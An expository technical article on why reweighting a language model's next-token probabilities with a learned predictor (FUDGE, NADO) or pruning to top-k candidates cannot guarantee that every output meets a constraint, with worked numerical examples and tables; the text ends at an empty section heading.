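# Why reweighting a language model's outputs cannot guarantee that every output meets a constraint

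## What it means to condition a language model on a constraint

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. People often need its output to meet a constraint. For example, a line of verse must have exactly ten syllables, or a parser must accept a database query. Producing such outputs is called controlled or constrained text generation. One family of methods leaves the model unchanged and multiplies its output probabilities at each step by a learned estimate of how likely the finished text is to meet the constraint. This reweighting raises the share of outputs that meet the constraint, but it does not ensure that all of them do.

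### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the prefix "So long and thanks for", and their example model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again. If the program draws "all", the model then assigns 0.77 to "the". The program stops when it draws a special end token.

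The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the probability that the next two words are "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. We write a(y) for the probability that the base model, which is the unmodified model, gives to a finished text y.

A constraint is a yes-or-no property of the finished text. We write b(y) = 1 if the text y satisfies the constraint and b(y) = 0 if it violates it. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) argues that conditioning on a constraint is difficult because the model picks tokens one at a time from left to right, while the constraint applies to the whole sequence. For example, a line of verse can go wrong at its second word without anyone being able to tell until the tenth syllable.

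### The target distribution

Satisfying a constraint is trivial if nothing else matters: a program that prints the same acceptable sentence every time will never violate it. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point this out and add a second requirement, that the outputs should otherwise stay as close as possible to what the base model would have produced. The distribution that meets both requirements is

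g(y) = a(y) b(y) / Z

where Z is the sum of a(y) b(y) over all texts. Multiplying by b(y) removes the violating texts, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. Z is also the probability that the base model satisfies the constraint with no help. If 2% of its outputs do, then Z = 0.02, and every satisfying text is 50 times as likely under g as it was before.

That factor is the same for every text that satisfies the constraint, so the relative probabilities of those texts do not change. Kim and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one placing the first cultivation of potatoes in South America and the other in Africa. If the base model makes the first 100 times as likely as the second, and both satisfy the constraint, the first is still 100 times as likely under g, which therefore preserves what the base model has learned about potatoes.

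"As close as possible" has an exact meaning too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖a) is the average of log(p(y)/a(y)) over texts drawn from p, and it is zero only when p and a are the same distribution. Take any distribution p that gives no probability to violating texts. On every text that p can produce, a(y) equals Z times g(y), and it follows that

KL(p‖a) = KL(p‖g) − log Z

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = g. So g is the unique closest distribution to the base model among those that always satisfy the constraint. Every such distribution differs from the base model by at least −log Z, which grows as the property becomes rarer in the base model's output.

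### The exact next-token rule

The formula for g covers whole texts, but a program that writes from left to right needs a probability for the next token. (Rejection sampling, which draws whole texts from the base model until one passes, avoids the problem and follows g exactly, at a cost that rises as Z falls.)

Let h(x) be the probability that the base model, continuing from the prefix x, ends with a text that satisfies the constraint. This is the future-satisfaction probability. Write xv for the prefix x with the token v added. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of v on the condition that the constraint will turn out to hold:

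g(v | x) = a(v | x) h(xv) / h(x)

The first factor is the base model's probability for v. The second is the chance of success after v is chosen, and the denominator is the chance of success before. Since h(x) is the sum of a(v | x) h(xv) over all tokens v, dividing by it only rescales the products to add up to one. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove the rule for texts that must conform to a grammar and identify it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way to condition a random process on a future event.

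Suppose the finished text has to contain the word "fish". After "So long and thanks for", let the future-satisfaction probability be 0.5 if the next word is "all", 0.1 for "the", 0.05 for "your" and 0.02 for "that". These four values are invented, but the base probabilities come from Jurafsky and Martin. Multiplying each word's base probability by its future-satisfaction probability gives 0.22, 0.033, 0.0075 and 0.0016. These products add up to about 0.262, which is the probability that a text continuing from the current prefix will contain "fish". Dividing by this sum raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.84 and lowers that of "the" from 0.33 to 0.13.

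A sampler that used the exact values of h at every step would satisfy the constraint every time. Before the first token, h equals Z, which is above zero as long as the base model can satisfy the constraint. Whenever h(x) is above zero, at least one of the products a(v | x) h(xv) must also be above zero, because they add up to h(x), so the sampler always has a token to draw. If no continuation of xv satisfies the constraint, then h(xv) = 0 and the sampler never draws v. The sampler therefore only moves to prefixes where h is above zero. Once it draws the end marker, h equals b(y), which is either 0 or 1, and must be 1 because h is still above zero.

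The same sampler also draws from g exactly. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a whole text gives a(y) b(y) / Z, because each h in a numerator cancels the h in the following denominator. Both arguments assume that every text eventually ends.

### FUDGE: replacing the exact value with an estimate

Computing h exactly is impractical because it requires adding up probabilities over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 continuations of length 20. *FUDGE: Controlled Text Generation with Future Discriminators* (Kevin Yang and Dan Klein, 2021) keeps the multiplication rule but replaces h with a learned estimate.

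The estimate comes from a classifier, the predictor, which takes a prefix and returns a number between 0 and 1. It is trained on finished texts, each labelled by whether it satisfies the constraint. Every prefix gets the label of the whole text, so a satisfying text of 30 tokens supplies 30 training examples, all labelled 1. If a prefix occurs in 100 training texts and 30 of them satisfy the constraint, the output that minimises the usual training loss for that prefix is 0.3. This is the future-satisfaction probability to the extent that the training texts resemble what the base model would write.

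Generation then repeats one cycle:

1. The base model gives its probabilities for the next token.
2. The program keeps the 200 likeliest tokens and discards the rest.
3. The predictor scores each of the 200 prefixes that these tokens would create.
4. The program multiplies each base probability by the matching score, rescales, and draws a token.

The second step saves computation because the predictor would otherwise have to score the whole vocabulary for every output token. In a public copy of the FUDGE code, the script *predict topic* by default keeps 200 candidates before the multiplication and cuts them to 10 afterwards.

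FUDGE uses only the base model's output scores, so the same base model can be used with different predictors. Yang and Klein tested it on poetry couplets, topic control and formality in machine translation, and it raised the share of outputs with the desired attribute. They also said that it cannot fully guarantee that every output has the attribute, because the predictor only approximates the true probability and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens. The argument for the exact sampler required h to be exactly zero at dead ends, which an approximate predictor does not ensure. It also required the sampler to be free to choose any token in the vocabulary, which the 200-token limit prevents.

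### Guarantee, fidelity and satisfaction rate

An approximate method can fall short of g in more than one way, and a single success figure doesn't distinguish between them. A sampler has a guarantee if its support, the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero, contains no violating text. Kim and colleagues write this condition on the sampler's distribution p as b(y) = 1 whenever p(y) > 0. Fidelity means that the satisfying texts keep the relative probabilities that the base model gave them. A sampler loses fidelity if it weights satisfying texts wrongly or can no longer produce some of them. The satisfaction rate is the share of outputs that satisfy the constraint.

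Masking, the standard technique for producing code and structured data, can ensure that every finished text is valid and still give the valid texts the wrong probabilities. At each step, a masking program sets a token's probability to zero if no valid text is possible after it, then rescales the rest. Alpay and Senturk prove that every text such a program finishes is valid. They then construct a tiny language model for which the probabilities are wrong. With their letters renamed K and M, the only valid texts are "K" and "MK". The base model starts with K 60% of the time and with M 40% of the time. After K, it stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise adds another K, which makes a valid text impossible. After M, it adds a K with probability 0.01 and then stops; otherwise it adds another M, which also makes a valid text impossible.

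The base model therefore produces "K" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "MK" with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. The table compares the base model with three other samplers. The last is hypothetical and follows g, except that one in a hundred of its outputs violates the constraint.

| Sampler | "K" | "MK" | Violating texts | Satisfaction rate | Odds of "K" to "MK" | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
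| Base model | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.936 | 6.4% | 15 to 1 | no |
| Exact rule | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0 | 100% | 15 to 1 | yes |
| Masking | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 100% | 1.5 to 1 | yes |
| 99% sampler | 0.928 | 0.062 | 0.01 | 99% | 15 to 1 | no |

By most measures of distance, the 99% sampler is much closer to g than masking is. Its largest error in the probability of any set of texts is 0.01, compared with 0.34 for masking. It is the better choice for someone who wants typical, well-proportioned output, but it still doesn't guarantee that every output meets the constraint. In 1,000 independent draws it produces ten violations on average, and the chance that it produces none is about 1 in 23,000. A short test can easily miss this, because 20 draws contain no violations 82% of the time, and the tester then records a satisfaction rate of 100%.

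Reported rates are usually averages over prompts as well, so a rate of 99% across a hundred prompts could mean that every prompt fails 1% of the time, or that one prompt always fails and the others never do.

The distortion from masking also occurs outside toy models. Alpay and Senturk show that masking agrees with the exact rule at a given prefix only if h is the same for every token that the mask allows. In their example, h is 0.1 after K and 0.01 after M, and masking does not account for this tenfold difference. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a similar case, in which masking makes some of 17 valid strings more likely than others, although all are equally likely under the base model. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that the same bias occurs when masking is combined with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. Kim and colleagues give an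 example from ordinary prose, a ban on the word "malaria". Under g, a sentence that begins "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" becomes less likely from its first words, because so many of its natural endings violate the ban. A program that only blocks the word will write that opening as often as before and then have to finish the sentence some other way.

Sun and Meel (2026) measured this effect in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* by giving 500 tasks with awkward rules about where keywords may appear to Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model. Unaided, the model followed the rules in 45.4% of the tasks. With the masking library XGrammar, it followed them in all 500, but a language model acting as judge rated the results 1.84 on a scale from 1 to 4. Sun and Meel's own method, which weights tokens by an estimate of their chance of success, also satisfied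 all 500 and scored 2.48. One task required at least one of six keywords, including "uses", to appear on both sides of an "and". With XGrammar, the model wrote a normal sentence about an actress who uses an iron to curl her hair, then repeated the word "end" dozens of times and, close to the length limit, wrote "and uses". A judge's rating is only an indirect sign of fidelity to the base model, but the base model seems unlikely to write that sentence often.

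Masking is equivalent to replacing h with 1 wherever it is above zero. It keeps the guarantee because the argument for the exact sampler depends only on whether h is zero. Fidelity depends on the ratios between the candidates' values of h, since an error that multiplies them all by the same factor cancels out in the rescaling. A predictor like FUDGE's uses a single learned number for both purposes, so its values must be in the right proportions among tokens that can still succeed and exactly zero for those that cannot.

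## Mathematical analysis of errors in the predictor

A sampler like FUDGE's applies the exact next-token rule with the predictor's estimate in place of h. Write f(x) for that estimate at the prefix x. The sampler then draws the token v with probability

q(v | x) = a(v | x) f(xv) / S(x)

where S(x) is the sum of a(w | x) f(xw) over all tokens w. Suppose for now that every token in the vocabulary is a candidate, so that f is the only source of error.

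### How violations get through

A token is forbidden at a given prefix if adding it takes h from above zero to zero. A finished text violates the constraint exactly when the sampler picked a forbidden token at some step. For a violating text, h starts at Z and ends at zero, so one of the tokens must have taken it to zero. Conversely, once h is zero, every text that the base model could still write violates the constraint.

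The leak at a prefix is the total probability that the sampler gives to forbidden tokens there. Let λₜ be the average leak at step t over the texts that have not yet failed. For texts of n tokens,

satisfaction rate = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the rate is 100% only if every leak is zero.

Suppose forbidden tokens hold 5% of the base probability at every step, and the predictor scores them 0.01 and all other tokens 0.9. Multiplying probability by score gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 for forbidden tokens and 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for the others, so the leak is 0.0005/0.8555, or about 0.0006. This is a good predictor by ordinary standards, and over 80 tokens it raises the satisfaction rate from 1.7% to 95%. Over 1,000 tokens, however, the rate is only 56%. The table shows how low the score for forbidden tokens would have to be.

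| Score for forbidden tokens | Leak per step | Satisfaction over 80 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (no guidance) | 5% | 1.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.058% | 95% | 56% |
| 0.001 | 0.0058% | 99.5% | 94% |
| 0.00001 | 0.000058% | 99.995% | 99.94% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The score of 0.9 for the permitted tokens is far too high. With 79 tokens still to come, the base model's real chance of avoiding every forbidden token is about 1.7%. This error doesn't affect the leak, because it is the same for all permitted tokens and the scores affect the leak only through their ratio of 90 to 1. The leak can also vary between steps. A single step with a leak of 5% reduces the chance of meeting the constraint as much as 88 steps like those in the example, so a predictor that works very well at almost every step can still fail at one difficult word.

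A user could also strengthen the guidance by raising every score to a power. Squaring the scores turns the ratio of 90 into 8,100 and raises the success rate over 1,000 tokens to 99.4%. But it also squares the ratios between permitted tokens. If one word is five times as likely as another to lead to success, the sampler treats it as 25 times as likely. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that an exponent α also multiplies the error in the logarithm of the score by α. Yang and Klein say that FUDGE's conditioning strength is easy to adjust, but they don't adjust it because the result would no longer follow Bayes' theorem.

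### Where the errors come from

A binary classifier normally computes a raw score s, which can be any real number, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Apart from rounding, this probability is above zero for every finite s. Training lowers s at prefixes that always fail, but under the usual cross-entropy loss the gradient with respect to s equals the output probability, so it shrinks as the output approaches zero. An output of 0.01 at such a prefix adds only about 0.01 to the loss. Under squared error, it adds 0.0001. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses squared error for most of its predictors.

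If all scores below some threshold were set to zero, the sampler could still choose dead ends that score above the threshold, and it could no longer choose permitted tokens that score below it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes the same two mistakes in systems that check a model's reasoning step by step. Accepting a faulty step may lead to a wrong answer, while rejecting a correct one may lead to an unnecessary "I don't know".

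More training data would help, but a finite sample cannot show that a probability is zero. If 1% of the continuations of some prefix satisfy the constraint, there is a 37% chance that 100 sampled continuations all fail, and the training data will then look the same as if no continuation could satisfy it. Most long prefixes occur at most once in the training data, so the classifier has to generalise from similar prefixes.

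How well the predictor generalises depends on what its network can represent. In an experiment on writing test cases for Python functions, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a predictor that averages the base model's internal states over the tokens so far and passes the result through a single layer of eight units. Two prefixes with nearly the same average get nearly the same score, even if one of them cannot be completed in a way that meets the constraint. The predictor is then misspecified, meaning that no setting of the network's parameters reproduces h. Even where a good setting exists, training may not find it.

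The predictor's training texts may also differ from the texts it scores during sampling. For poetry, Yang and Klein trained their predictors on 10 million texts from the base model, GPT-2 Medium, and then tested them on completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The training set contained essentially no correct couplets. For formality in translation, they trained the predictor on a separate corpus of formal and informal sentences, which included none of the translation model's output. Meng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, object that the formula then multiplies two probabilities from different distributions. Their method, NADO, trains the predictor on samples from the base model. On the same translation task, it raised the average formality score from FUDGE's 0.51 to 0.54, and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations,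 from 18.0 to 20.8. NADO also uses a different training objective from FUDGE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

Combining several predictors can introduce a further error. FUDGE's poetry system has separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence, and it adds their log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities. This is correct only if the properties are independent given the prefix, which Yang and Klein expected to be roughly true. Suppose that after one candidate word, half of the possible continuations have the right metre, the other half have the right rhyme, and none has both. Two perfect predictors would each return 0.5, and their product would be 0.25, although the true probability of meeting both constraints is 0. If after another candidate the same half of the continuations has both properties, the product is again 0.25,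 although the true probability is 0.5. The sampler therefore gives both words the same weight, even though neither predictor has made an error.

### Small errors that build up but never break the constraint

Errors in the predictor can distort the output distribution without causing any violations. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the predictor is almost right everywhere and the sampler always satisfies the constraint, but the distribution of its outputs is far from the target g. The base model writes strings of n letters, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time, and the constraint bans C. If a prefix has no C, h is (2/3)^k, where k is the number of letters still to come; otherwise h is zero. The predictor returns (1 + ε)h when the latest letter is A and exactly h in all other cases.

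The sampler never writes a C, because zero times 1 + ε is still zero. A and B are equally likely under g, but the sampler picks A with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% for ε = 0.1. This difference is hard to notice in a single letter, but it favors A at every step. Over n letters, the expected number of A's is too high by about εn/4, while the standard deviation of that number is about √n/2. The ratio of the bias to the standard deviation therefore grows in proportion to ε√n. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the sampler and g, which is the largest error in the probability of any set of texts, is at least of order ε√n until it approaches its maximum of 1. With ε = 0.1, the distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

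The constraint still holds because the error is multiplicative, meaning that f(x)/h(x) always lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. A positive estimate of a zero value would violate any bound of this kind, so a theorem that assumes such a bound also assumes that the predictor is exactly zero at every dead end, which leaves only fidelity to prove. The predictors described so far do not meet that assumption.

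### An estimate that arrives one token late

In the second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random bits. Under the target distribution, each bit is 1 with probability 0.73, which is a soft preference for ones rather than a yes-or-no constraint. The predictor returns the value that was correct one bit earlier, so its estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of two. However, this value doesn't depend on the latest bit, so both candidates for that bit get the same score, and the score cancels out in the rescaling. The guidance therefore has no effect, and the sampler writes random bits just as the base model would.

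In one setting with a yes-or-no constraint, the text has 32 bits in eight blocks of four. The base model picks the first three bits of each block at random, then sets the fourth to 1 if the number of ones among them is odd and to 0 if it is even. The constraint requires the fourth bit of every block to be 0. The third bit therefore decides whether a block succeeds, but the result is visible only in the fourth. A predictor that can detect a wrong fourth bit but cannot compute whether a count is odd will give both options for the third bit the same score. The sampler then picks the wrong third bit half the time, a leak of 50%, so the chance of completing all eight blocks is 1 in 256. If the predictor gives the wrong fourth bit a score of zero, the sampler has nothing left to draw and must start again.

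Networks trained by gradient descent have difficulty learning to compute whether a count is odd. When Rohatgi and colleagues trained predictors on a version of this task with blocks of five bits, the predictors learned to judge the last bit of a block much sooner than the one before it. Between those two points in training, they behaved like the delayed estimate. Here the multiplicative error is infinite because the predictor gives a positive score where h is zero, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that the conditions of their theorems do not strictly hold.

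Ordinary text has similar delays because a clause is often easier to judge once it is complete. By then, a sampler that only moves forward cannot change it. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* therefore mainly proposes a sampler that can delete tokens. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) proves a quadratic lower bound on the number of queries for a general version of the problem, so the random walk behind that sampler is optimal. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous data.

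### Self-consistent estimates

A learned estimate usually lacks a property of h on which the exact rule relies: its value at a prefix is the weighted average of its values one token later. An estimate that has this property is self-consistent:

f(x) = sum of a(v | x) f(xv) over all tokens v

The right-hand side is S(x), the number the sampler divides by. If f is self-consistent, the f in each numerator therefore cancels the next denominator, as h does in the exact rule. The probability of a whole text y is then a(y) f(y)/f(start), where f(start) is the estimate before the first token. Only errors in f at the start and at the complete text affect this probability, because the values at intermediate prefixes cancel.

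The example with A, B and C shows what happens when the estimate is not self-consistent. After a B, the predictor's estimate is right, but the average of its estimates after the next letter is too high by a factor of 1 + ε/2. These factors multiply at every step, so with ε = 0.1 and 100 letters, a string of only B's becomes 131 times rarer than it is under g. If a self-consistent estimate had the same 10% accuracy, no satisfying text could become rarer by a factor of more than 1.1² = 1.21.

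Meng and colleagues had put this into two bounds in the NADO paper. Suppose that f(x)/h(x) lies between 1/δ and δ at every prefix, and let L be the length of the text. Then

KL(g‖q) < (2L + 2) ln δ

and if f is also self-consistent,

KL(g‖q) < 2 ln δ

For δ = 1.1 and 100 tokens, the first bound is about 19, which permits almost any distortion. The second is 0.19, which limits the total variation distance to about 0.31. Rohatgi and colleagues prove two similar bounds for total variation, only one of which grows with the length.

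NADO adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two sides of the equation. This brings the estimate closer to self-consistency but doesn't guarantee it. Another approach is to train a second language model and define f through the ratio of its next-token probabilities to those of the base model. The equation then holds automatically, and reweighting amounts to sampling from the second model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier researchers found such implicit estimates better at guiding single tokens. But a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the second model can also produce outputs that violate the constraint.

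Self-consistency also does little to limit the size of the error. Suppose the condition with δ holds only at prefixes that can still succeed, and dead ends may have positive scores. The cancellation still works, so the satisfaction rate is at least 1/δ² at any length, or 83% for δ = 1.1. Now take the earlier case of 80 tokens, in which the base model satisfies the constraint 1.7% of the time. Suppose a self-consistent predictor scores finished texts 0.9 if they satisfy the constraint and 0.01 if they violate it. The satisfying texts have a total weight of 0.017 × 0.9, or about 0.015, and the violating texts have a total weight of 0.983 × 0.01, or about 0.010, so only about 60% of the outputs satisfy the constraint.

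The predictor in the first example, which isn't self-consistent, reached 95% with the same two scores because it rated every permitted token at 0.9, even when the finished output was unlikely to meet the constraint. The self-consistent predictor accurately scores a permitted first token at about 0.025, so a dead end's score of 0.01 is about 40% as large.

This fits an experiment in which Meng and colleagues generated sentences with required keywords. When they trained NADO for longer without the penalty, the sentences got worse, but control over the keywords did not. The penalty seems to have protected fidelity more than it protected the constraint.

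### Why a bound on additive error is not enough

Standard results in learning theory bound the additive error, f(x) − h(x), but not the ratio of f(x) to h(x). The same additive error can be harmless or serious, depending on the value of the permitted tokens. Suppose the forbidden tokens have 5% of the base probability and a score of 0.01. If the permitted tokens have a true and estimated value of 0.9, the reweighted model chooses a forbidden token 0.06% of the time. If their value is 0.02, it does so 2.6% of the time, more than 40 times as often. A bound on additive error is therefore least useful when the constraint is hard for the base model to meet, which is also when people most need the guidance.

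Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a predictor with very small errors is almost no help. The base model writes n random bits, and only one string, unknown to the sampler, satisfies the constraint. The predictor estimates h, the probability that the base model will complete a given prefix into that string. It returns zero for every prefix in the first half of the string and the exact value of h in the second half. In the first half h is at most 2^(−n/2), so the additive error never exceeds that. For 100 bits the error is below 10^(−15), far smaller than that of any trained network. Yet the predictor is useless until the sampler has guessed the first 50 bits, which takes about 10^15 attempts. This limitation applies to every algorithm that uses these estimates, including those that backtrack, because the estimates contain no information about the first half.

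A bound on the predictor's average error can also fail, even if it is multiplicative. A predictor trained on the base model's samples is accurate on the prefixes that the base model tends to write, but guidance is meant to steer the sampler toward other prefixes. In another construction by Rohatgi and colleagues, the average ratio error under the base model is exponentially small. All of the error lies on prefixes that the base model almost never reaches, but at least half of the target's probability belongs to a single text that passes through them. FUDGE's couplet task has a similar problem because its training set has almost no correct examples. Meng and colleagues address the problem by drawing some training texts from a partly trained version of NADO, which satisfies the constraint more often than the base model, and weighting them to correct for the change in distribution.

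An additive error bound becomes useful if it is scaled to the difficulty of the task. Suppose the error never exceeds εZ, where Z is the rate at which the base model satisfies the constraint. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that adding εZ to every estimate then yields a predictor good enough for their backtracking sampler to give most texts that satisfy the constraint a reasonable share of the probability. The correction works by making every score positive, so it also removes any exact zeros. A sampler that relied on the corrected scores alone would give some probability to every dead end it met, so the finished text would need a separate check.

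### How large the errors are in trained predictors

These proofs establish how errors in the predictor distort the output, and how much distortion an error of a given size causes, but not how large the errors are. For NADO, the evidence suggests that the condition behind the two bounds, that f is within a finite factor of h everywhere, did not hold. If it had, the sampler would have included every keyword, apart from any losses in decoding. Meng and colleagues report keyword coverage of 96.7%, 91.9% and 97.1% on three datasets with NADO's standard setup.

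Inverting the formula for the satisfaction rate gives an estimate of the typical leak. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of matched brackets, then gave it an unusual opening that it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. Reweighting with a trained predictor raised this to 58%. The completions have 17 tokens, so the average leak fell from about 19% per token to about 3%. At that rate, only 8% of 80-token outputs would be correct. In a related run with a success rate of about one half, the leak was far from even across tokens, and the first fatal mistake came most often at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth token.

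Brackets are a convenient test because a program can immediately tell whether a prefix is a dead end. No such program exists for formality or topic, so researchers can estimate h only by sampling many continuations of each prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open the question of when standard training produces a predictor that meets their conditions.

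## Mathematical analysis of discarding unlikely tokens

Pruning can cause violations even when the predictor makes no errors. Let the predictor return h exactly, and let the sampler consider only the k likeliest next tokens under the base model. It then draws each candidate v with probability

q(v | x) = a(v | x) h(xv) / Sₖ(x)

where Sₖ(x) is the sum of a(w | x) h(xw) over the k candidates. Over the whole vocabulary this sum equals h(x), which is why the exact sampler always had a token to draw while h(x) was above zero. Over k candidates the sum can be smaller than h(x), and it can be zero. The predictor and the sampler don't match: h(x) counts every continuation that the base model could write, including those that begin with a token the sampler will discard.

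### A dead end with a perfect predictor

Suppose every text has two tokens and must end in z. The base model starts with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. After A, it writes u with probability 0.5, v with 0.3 and z with 0.2. After B, it writes u with probability 0.85 and z with 0.15. The model therefore satisfies the constraint with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18.

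The future-satisfaction probability h is 0.2 after A and 0.15 after B. Exact reweighting gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B a weight of 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, so it picks A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time. Because h is zero after u or v, the next token is always z, and every output satisfies the constraint.

With k = 2, the first step doesn't change because it has only two candidates, so the sampler still picks A two times in three. But z is only the third most likely token after A, so the sampler discards it and keeps u and v, which both violate the constraint. After B, z is the second most likely token, so the sampler keeps it. The satisfaction rate therefore falls from 100% to one in three. The predictor's value of 0.2 for A was correct for the base model, but all of it came from z, which the sampler discards after A.

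With 200 candidates, this happens only if all 200 fail, which is unlikely for a loose property such as formality but easier to imagine for a rhyme. Yang and Klein describe a couplet in which FUDGE had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable and wrote "pretty" first to make room for "clear". If "clear" had been the 300th most likely word after "pretty", a predictor trained on the base model's own texts would still have raised the score of "pretty" because "clear" could follow it, but the sampler would then have discarded "clear".

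Theoretical work sometimes assumes that dead ends do not occur. *Constrained Decoding* (2026), which analyzes when masking improves a model's answers, assumes that at least one permitted token has positive probability at every step, and notes that otherwise there is nothing to sample. An unpruned language model gives every token positive probability, so the assumption requires only that some token is permitted. With pruning, at least one permitted token must also remain after the unlikely tokens are discarded.

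### What happens at the dead end

If the predictor returns exact zeros, both products after A are zero and the rescaling step divides zero by zero. The program then cannot draw a token and must stop or start again, which at least makes the failure visible.

A neural predictor almost never returns an exact zero. Suppose it scores "A u" at 0.001 and "A v" at 0.002, and is correct everywhere else. The products are 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 and 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0006. Rescaling turns them into 45% and 55%, so the sampler always produces a violating text. If z were still a candidate, its product would be 0.2, and u and v would together have a probability of only about 0.5%. With the same predictor, pruning raises the probability of a violation at this prefix from about 0.5% to 100%.

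Rescaling hides a useful number, the sum of the products before rescaling. After the prefix A, this sum is only 0.0011, although the predictor scored A at 0.2. With a perfect predictor, the ratio Sₖ(x)/h(x) equals the probability that the target distribution g gives to the surviving candidates, so a program could treat a very low ratio as a warning. This warning is less reliable with a learned predictor, because its scores at successive prefixes are often inconsistent even without pruning.

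### Restarting and other repairs

If the program detects the dead end and starts again from the first token, every output it returns meets the constraint. In the example, each attempt succeeds one time in three, so the program needs three attempts on average. But every attempt that begins with A fails, so "B z" becomes the only possible output, even though "A z" should make up two thirds of the outputs. With k = 1, the program restarts forever, because the sampler always starts with A and always discards z.

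Another repair is to train the predictor on texts from the base model with the same pruning as the sampler, so that it estimates the chance that this pruned model will satisfy the constraint. In the example, that chance is 0 after A and 0.15 after B, so the sampler always chooses B and never reaches the dead end. The earlier proof for the exact sampler still applies, with the pruned model in place of the base model, provided that the pruned model can satisfy the constraint. Like restarting, this method produces "B z" every time, but without wasted attempts. However, only 6% of the training texts satisfy the constraint, instead of 18%, and any change to k requires a new predictor.

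In the example, raising k to 3 solves the problem. The program can also enlarge k only when it needs to. Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Chandomitra*, present a dataset for turning English prose into Sanskrit verse and try several ways of generating the verse with existing models. One method tests the 25 likeliest tokens against the metre at each step and considers more if none of them fits. With an exact h, this rule restores the guarantee, because h(x) > 0 means that some token in the vocabulary can lead to success. In the example it also restores the right proportions, since the sampler finds z after A. In general it recovers only some of the lost texts, because the program doesn't look for more tokens if one acceptable token survives pruning. With a learned predictor, the program needs a threshold for when to consider more tokens, because no candidate scores exactly zero.

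It also matters whether a cut comes before or after the multiplication. The public FUDGE script for topics cuts the list a second time, to 10 tokens, after the multiplication. If texts have a maximum length and h takes it into account, this second cut cannot create a dead end under a perfect predictor. The cut keeps the tokens with the highest products, so if any token has a product above zero, at least one such token remains. The cut can still remove acceptable texts, and it saves no work because the predictor has already scored every candidate.

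The table shows what each sampler would do in the example, always with exact values of h or of its pruned equivalent.

| Sampler | "A z" | "B z" | Violation or no output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 6% | 82% |
| Reweighting over all tokens | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Reweighting with k = 2 | 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| The same with restarts | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| k = 2, predictor fitted to the pruned model | 0 | 100% | 0 |
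| k = 2, enlarged at dead ends | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Cut to 2 after the multiplication | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 |

### The cost of keeping more tokens

FUDGE's predictor scores one prefix at a time, so without pruning, a text of 80 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need four million scores. With 200 candidates per step, it needs 16,000. Yang and Klein describe the limit as an approximation to the full distribution that saves computation, and they compared 100, 200 and 400 candidates. Newer methods limit candidates for the same reason. *SyRuP* (2026), which uses a learned reward to make models follow their instructions more closely, reranks only the top k tokens to avoid computing rewards for the whole vocabulary. This also restricts the choice to tokens that are already plausible under the base model, which the paper gives as a second reason. A larger k would require more computation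 and admit less plausible tokens.

Jagadeeshan and colleagues measured the negative effect on 1,421 test passages, using an exact metre check instead of a learned predictor. The metre fixes the number of syllables and the weight of some of them.

| Candidates | Verses in correct metre | Time per verse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.30% | 0.16 s |
| 25 | 99.86% | 0.22 s |
| 50 | 99.93% | 0.41 s |
| 100 | 99.93% | 0.74 s |

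These percentages correspond to about ten failures, then two, one and one. Raising k from 10 to 25 removed most of the failures, but raising it from 50 to 100 nearly doubled the time without reducing them further. In all four rows, the program always picked the most likely token that fit the metre. When it drew at random among the fitting tokens instead, at a temperature of 0.7, the rate fell to 72.56%, so k mattered less here than how the program picked from the list.

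A predictor that scores all tokens at once would remove the main reason for pruning. The second language model described earlier, whose probabilities define the estimate through a ratio, does this in a single run. Each run takes more compute than a run of a small classifier, and some outputs can still violate the constraint.

### Texts that pruning puts out of reach

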